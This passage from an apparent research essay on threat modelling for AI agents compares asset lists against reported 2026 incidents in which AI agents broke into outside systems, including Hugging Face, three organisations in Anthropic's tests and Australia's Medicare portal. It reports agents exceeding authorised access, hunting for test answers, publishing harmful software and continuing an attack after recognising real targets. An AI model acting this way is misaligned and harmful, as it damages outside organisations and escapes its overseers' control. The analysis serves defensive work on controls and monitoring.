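A researcher and an applied cryptographer tried to diagram the threats users had reported across their devices and data flows, but gave up because they couldn't make the diagram both accurate and meaningful. Their failure is especially relevant to asset lists. The workshop's table linking values to components serves a similar purpose, but it covers only one agent and a handful of components.

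People can disagree even about whose losses to study. A participant who worked with groups that society often treats as criminal faced scepticism, as if recognising threats to these people meant approving of what they did. A company that leaves someone off its list of victims may also be judging who deserves protection.

Interviews can reveal habits and difficulties that published papers leave out, but they rely on what people remember and choose to tell. Usman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that all their participants were in North America or Europe and that they recruited some through personal connections.

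The interviews can't show whether asking people about threats makes them safer. The field has no standard for reporting what happens after a study, such as whether anyone adopted its recommendations. One participant had published a recommendation for gender-based matching, and a major platform introduced a similar feature the following year, but the participant couldn't say whether the paper influenced it.

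## Who was harmed in reported agent incidents

AI agents have now harmed real organisations, so past incidents can show whether an analyst using either kind of asset list would have thought of the victims. Because the companies involved may never have published their lists, the comparison below uses lists that a careful analyst could have written in advance, knowing the agent's job and what it could reach.

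### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of how well they could attack computers. AI companies run such tests before deciding how to release their models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

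Besides harming Hugging Face, the agents gained control of part of an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI delayed some training runs in response. OpenAI was therefore a victim of its own agents, although it says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said outside advisers were helping it check the effects on other third parties.

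A component list for the test would have covered OpenAI's research cluster, credentials and model weights. It would have left out Hugging Face and the Modal customer, because neither was part of the system. A victim-and-value list might have included "other companies on the internet", but it probably wouldn't have named these two.

Shostack's second meaning of "asset", the things attackers care about, works better in this case. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An analyst could have asked what a model would look for if it couldn't solve the test, answered "the solutions", and then asked who might have them. That leads fairly directly to Hugging Face, and perhaps also to Modal's customer,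 which was running a related test, though this is much easier to see afterwards.

### Three organisations in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, its model Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

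| Victim | Connection with the test | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| A company with a website | Its web address matched the fictional target's name | Credentials, and the confidentiality of a database with several hundred rows of business data |
| A security company | None | Credentials, which Claude used to enter more of the company's systems |
| A third company | None; Claude came across it while looking for other targets | The security of an application on the internet |

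Claude published harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including a scanner that the security company uses to check software for malware. Nobody could have predicted that this particular company would be affected, since Claude didn't target it and had no indication that it existed. An analyst could at best have listed "anyone who runs software that the agent publishes". Anthropic doesn't identify who ran the other 14 systems. In the third incident, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one, so it had some contact with many organisations that don't count as victims.

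To protect its own assets, Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. It now writes that it needs to change how it models threats from tests with only fictional scenarios, which "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside them is real. A capable agent can be dangerous even in an environment that contains nothing sensitive.

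This is good evidence against listing only the owner's valuables as assets. An analyst looking for things worth stealing in the test environment would have found almost nothing and might have given it a low priority. But a list of components could have included the network connection. Both Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment, wrongly believed that it had no internet access. Anthropic says that checking this carefully was one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Such a check could have protected all three organisations without anyone having to identify them beforehand.

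Two of the three victims hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, even though they probably had threat models and defences of their own. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A company that leaves outsiders off its asset list may assume that they have such protections.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent harmed Services Australia, the agency that runs a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines, a task much like the holiday agent's, and it gained unauthorised access to the portal.

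At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a journalist asked how many of the country's 27 million people the incident had affected. Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual. The portal contains statistics, and investigators didn't believe the agent had accessed personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email, tabled in parliament, in which OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or deleted anything. Services Australia therefore lost the confidentiality of some files and, to a small extent, the integrity of its server. Its staff also had to investigate and repair the weakness.

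An analyst listing the possible victims of an agent that researches health spending would probably start with patients, though as far as anyone knows, none of them suffered. The website's operator is a less obvious victim. The victim-and-value list for the holiday agent did include a website operator, the Catalan government, but the loss it listed was an overloaded website. An analyst who had thought only of overloading might have limited how many requests the agent could send, which wouldn't have protected the non-public files.

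The incident's severity is also hard to grade. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister: "The impact is relatively minor, but the incident is very serious." A team that ranks threats by the damage they cause would put this one near the bottom. Marles was more concerned that the agent had entered a government system without authorisation. To reflect his view, a victim-and-value list would need an entry such as "the government's control over who enters its systems", which the government can lose even when an intruder does little damage. Safety researchers disagree about loss of control for the same reason.

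It is less clear whether the agent harmed anyone else. It had also approached the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Marles said it had used these three sites only as a member of the public might. But both states' premiers said the breach had affected their agencies, and Information Age describes a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute.

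The delay in telling Services Australia was arguably a further harm. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the intrusion. The agency's staff first saw the email nearly 36 hours after it arrived. Until then, anyone else who discovered the weakness could have used it. A list of victims and what they value could include an outsider's interest in hearing about an intrusion quickly. Including it would lead a company to find the right contact and set a deadline for notifying them.

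### When the owner bears the harm

*Owner-Harm* opens with three cases in which, according to Zhang and Jiang, the organisation that deployed the agent was harmed. Security researchers demonstrated two of them. In August 2024, PromptArmor disclosed that an attacker could make Slack AI, an assistant in the workplace messaging service, reveal credentials from private channels. In January 2024, Zenity Research showed that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot forward sensitive emails to outsiders.

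Zhang and Jiang call each of these a "real case", but the evidence they describe shows only what an attacker could do. They don't identify a company that lost anything to a criminal this way, so neither case clearly meets their own definition of harm to an owner. The two cases are still useful for finding weaknesses, and credentials and emails would appear on almost any component list.

In the third case, in March 2026, an agent at Meta posted on an internal forum without authorisation, and operational data was actually exposed for two hours. An analyst could have anticipated this by listing either the company's data as a component or that data's confidentiality as something Meta could lose. If any of the data described Meta's users, they may have been victims too, and an analyst who listed victims would be more likely to notice them.

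Zhang and Jiang also cite a February 2024 ruling by a British Columbia tribunal that Air Canada had to honour refund terms its chatbot had offered without authorisation. The chatbot is a borderline example of an agent because it gave information and didn't act through tools.

They count the case as harm to the owner, but the airline bore the cost only because the tribunal ruled against it. If the airline had won, the customer would have lost a refund that the chatbot had promised. An analyst who lists only the owner's losses might then find no harm, even though the chatbot had given the same answer. A victim-and-value list would include the customer's money whoever won. Intel's component list includes the system's outputs, so it would cover the false answer, but it wouldn't show who might rely on that answer.

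### From "third parties" to a control

The table below compares what an analyst could plausibly have written on each list before these events. It excludes the Slack and Copilot demonstrations because they have no known victims.

| Incident | Who was harmed | Relation to the agent | Likely entry on a component list | Likely entry on a victim-and-value list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests | Hugging Face; Modal's customer | Outsiders | Network connection | Third parties, or companies that hold test answers |
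| OpenAI's tests | OpenAI | Owner | Research cluster; credentials | The owner's control of its systems |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations | Outsiders | Network connection | Third parties |
| Medicare portal | Services Australia | Operator of a website that the agent used | Web access; perhaps outside services | Website operators |
| Meta forum post | Meta | Owner | Operational data | The owner's confidentiality |
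| Air Canada ruling | The airline; potentially its customer | Owner and user | The chatbot's answers | The airline's and customers' money |

Both lists cover the owner's losses reasonably well. They differ mainly in how they treat outsiders, and neither is enough by itself. An analyst who lists the network connection may consider only attacks on it, not what the agent could do to others through it. "Third parties" includes every outsider in the table, but the entry is too vague to be much use until the team works out how the agent could reach them.

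An analyst needs to know less about outsiders when the agent doesn't have to interact with them. Anthropic's tests didn't require internet access, so engineers could have protected everyone on the internet by closing the connection and checking that it was closed. They needed to recognise that the agent could hurt outsiders, but not to know who the outsiders were or what they valued.

The Medicare agent needed web access for its research. A list of permitted websites might not have helped, because the portal publishes the kind of statistics the agent was looking for and could reasonably have been on the list. Any restriction had to let the agent read published figures but keep it out of non-public files. An analyst who asks what the website's operator wants to protect is more likely to think of that distinction. One possible rule would require the agent to stop when a site refuses a request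 and tell the person who set the task.

The analyst can make "third parties" more useful by restating it as a hazard, such as "the agent uses a computer system in a way that the system's operator hasn't authorised". This hazard covers Hugging Face, Anthropic's three victims and Services Australia, as well as organisations the analyst has never heard of. The team can then decide which systems the agent may use and what it may do on them.

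Some of these rules can go into the agent's instructions. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have accessed the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. This is plausible, since agents in the study by Zhou and colleagues were much less likely to cause harm when their instructions described the danger. However, one of Anthropic's three models kept attacking the first company even after recognising that its systems were real. That model might have ignored a rule too, which is a reason to enforce rules in separate software, as Doshi and colleagues prefer.

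Monitoring can also help outsiders, even when it doesn't prevent the harm. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they unexpectedly contact the internet. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. The government heard about it much sooner than Services Australia had.

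### Which incidents become public

Once the victim is known, it is easy to find a matching entry on a hypothetical asset list, especially an entry like "third parties", which covers any outsider. A fairer test would compare lists that teams wrote before an agent went into use with what later went wrong. The lists would need to include the proposed controls, so that a team couldn't get credit just for writing "everyone".

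The public record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify victims, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies using agents, cautions that the two companies' July disclosures don't establish a pattern across the industry.

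Harm to outsiders could be more common than these cases suggest, because some victims never notice it, or less common, because break-ins at other organisations attract attention. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that after the Hugging Face incident the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian websites. The cases in *Owner-Harm* overrepresent harm to owners, because Zhang and Jiang chose them to illustrate it. Together, these cases can't support an estimate of how often agents harm owners rather than outsiders.

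The way companies look for incidents affects which victims they find. In its July review, Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Such a review can identify a company whose server an agent entered, but would be unlikely to identify a supplier the agent paid late or a customer it misinformed. This may be why most known outside victims are organisations with computer systems. These organisations also fit fairly easily on a component list that extends beyond the owner. People who would appear only on a victim-and-value list are probably the least likely to appear in the companies' reports.

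Even records organised by victim can be vague. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare incident alongside a $439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for a government department, which contained references that AI had allegedly invented. The department had paid for the report and got a partial refund, whereas Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's research. Records would be much more useful for writing an asset list if they also gave each victim's relation to the system and what the victim lost.

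Australia's government may improve the evidence by requiring AI companies to report incidents. In November it accepted the recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare incident, including one to consider such a requirement. It didn't release the review's findings, according to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Infobae adds that the government's announcement doesn't define when a model counts as out of control. If the eventual definition covers only break-ins and similar misconduct, companies still won't have to report an agent that harms someone through an ordinary mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier.
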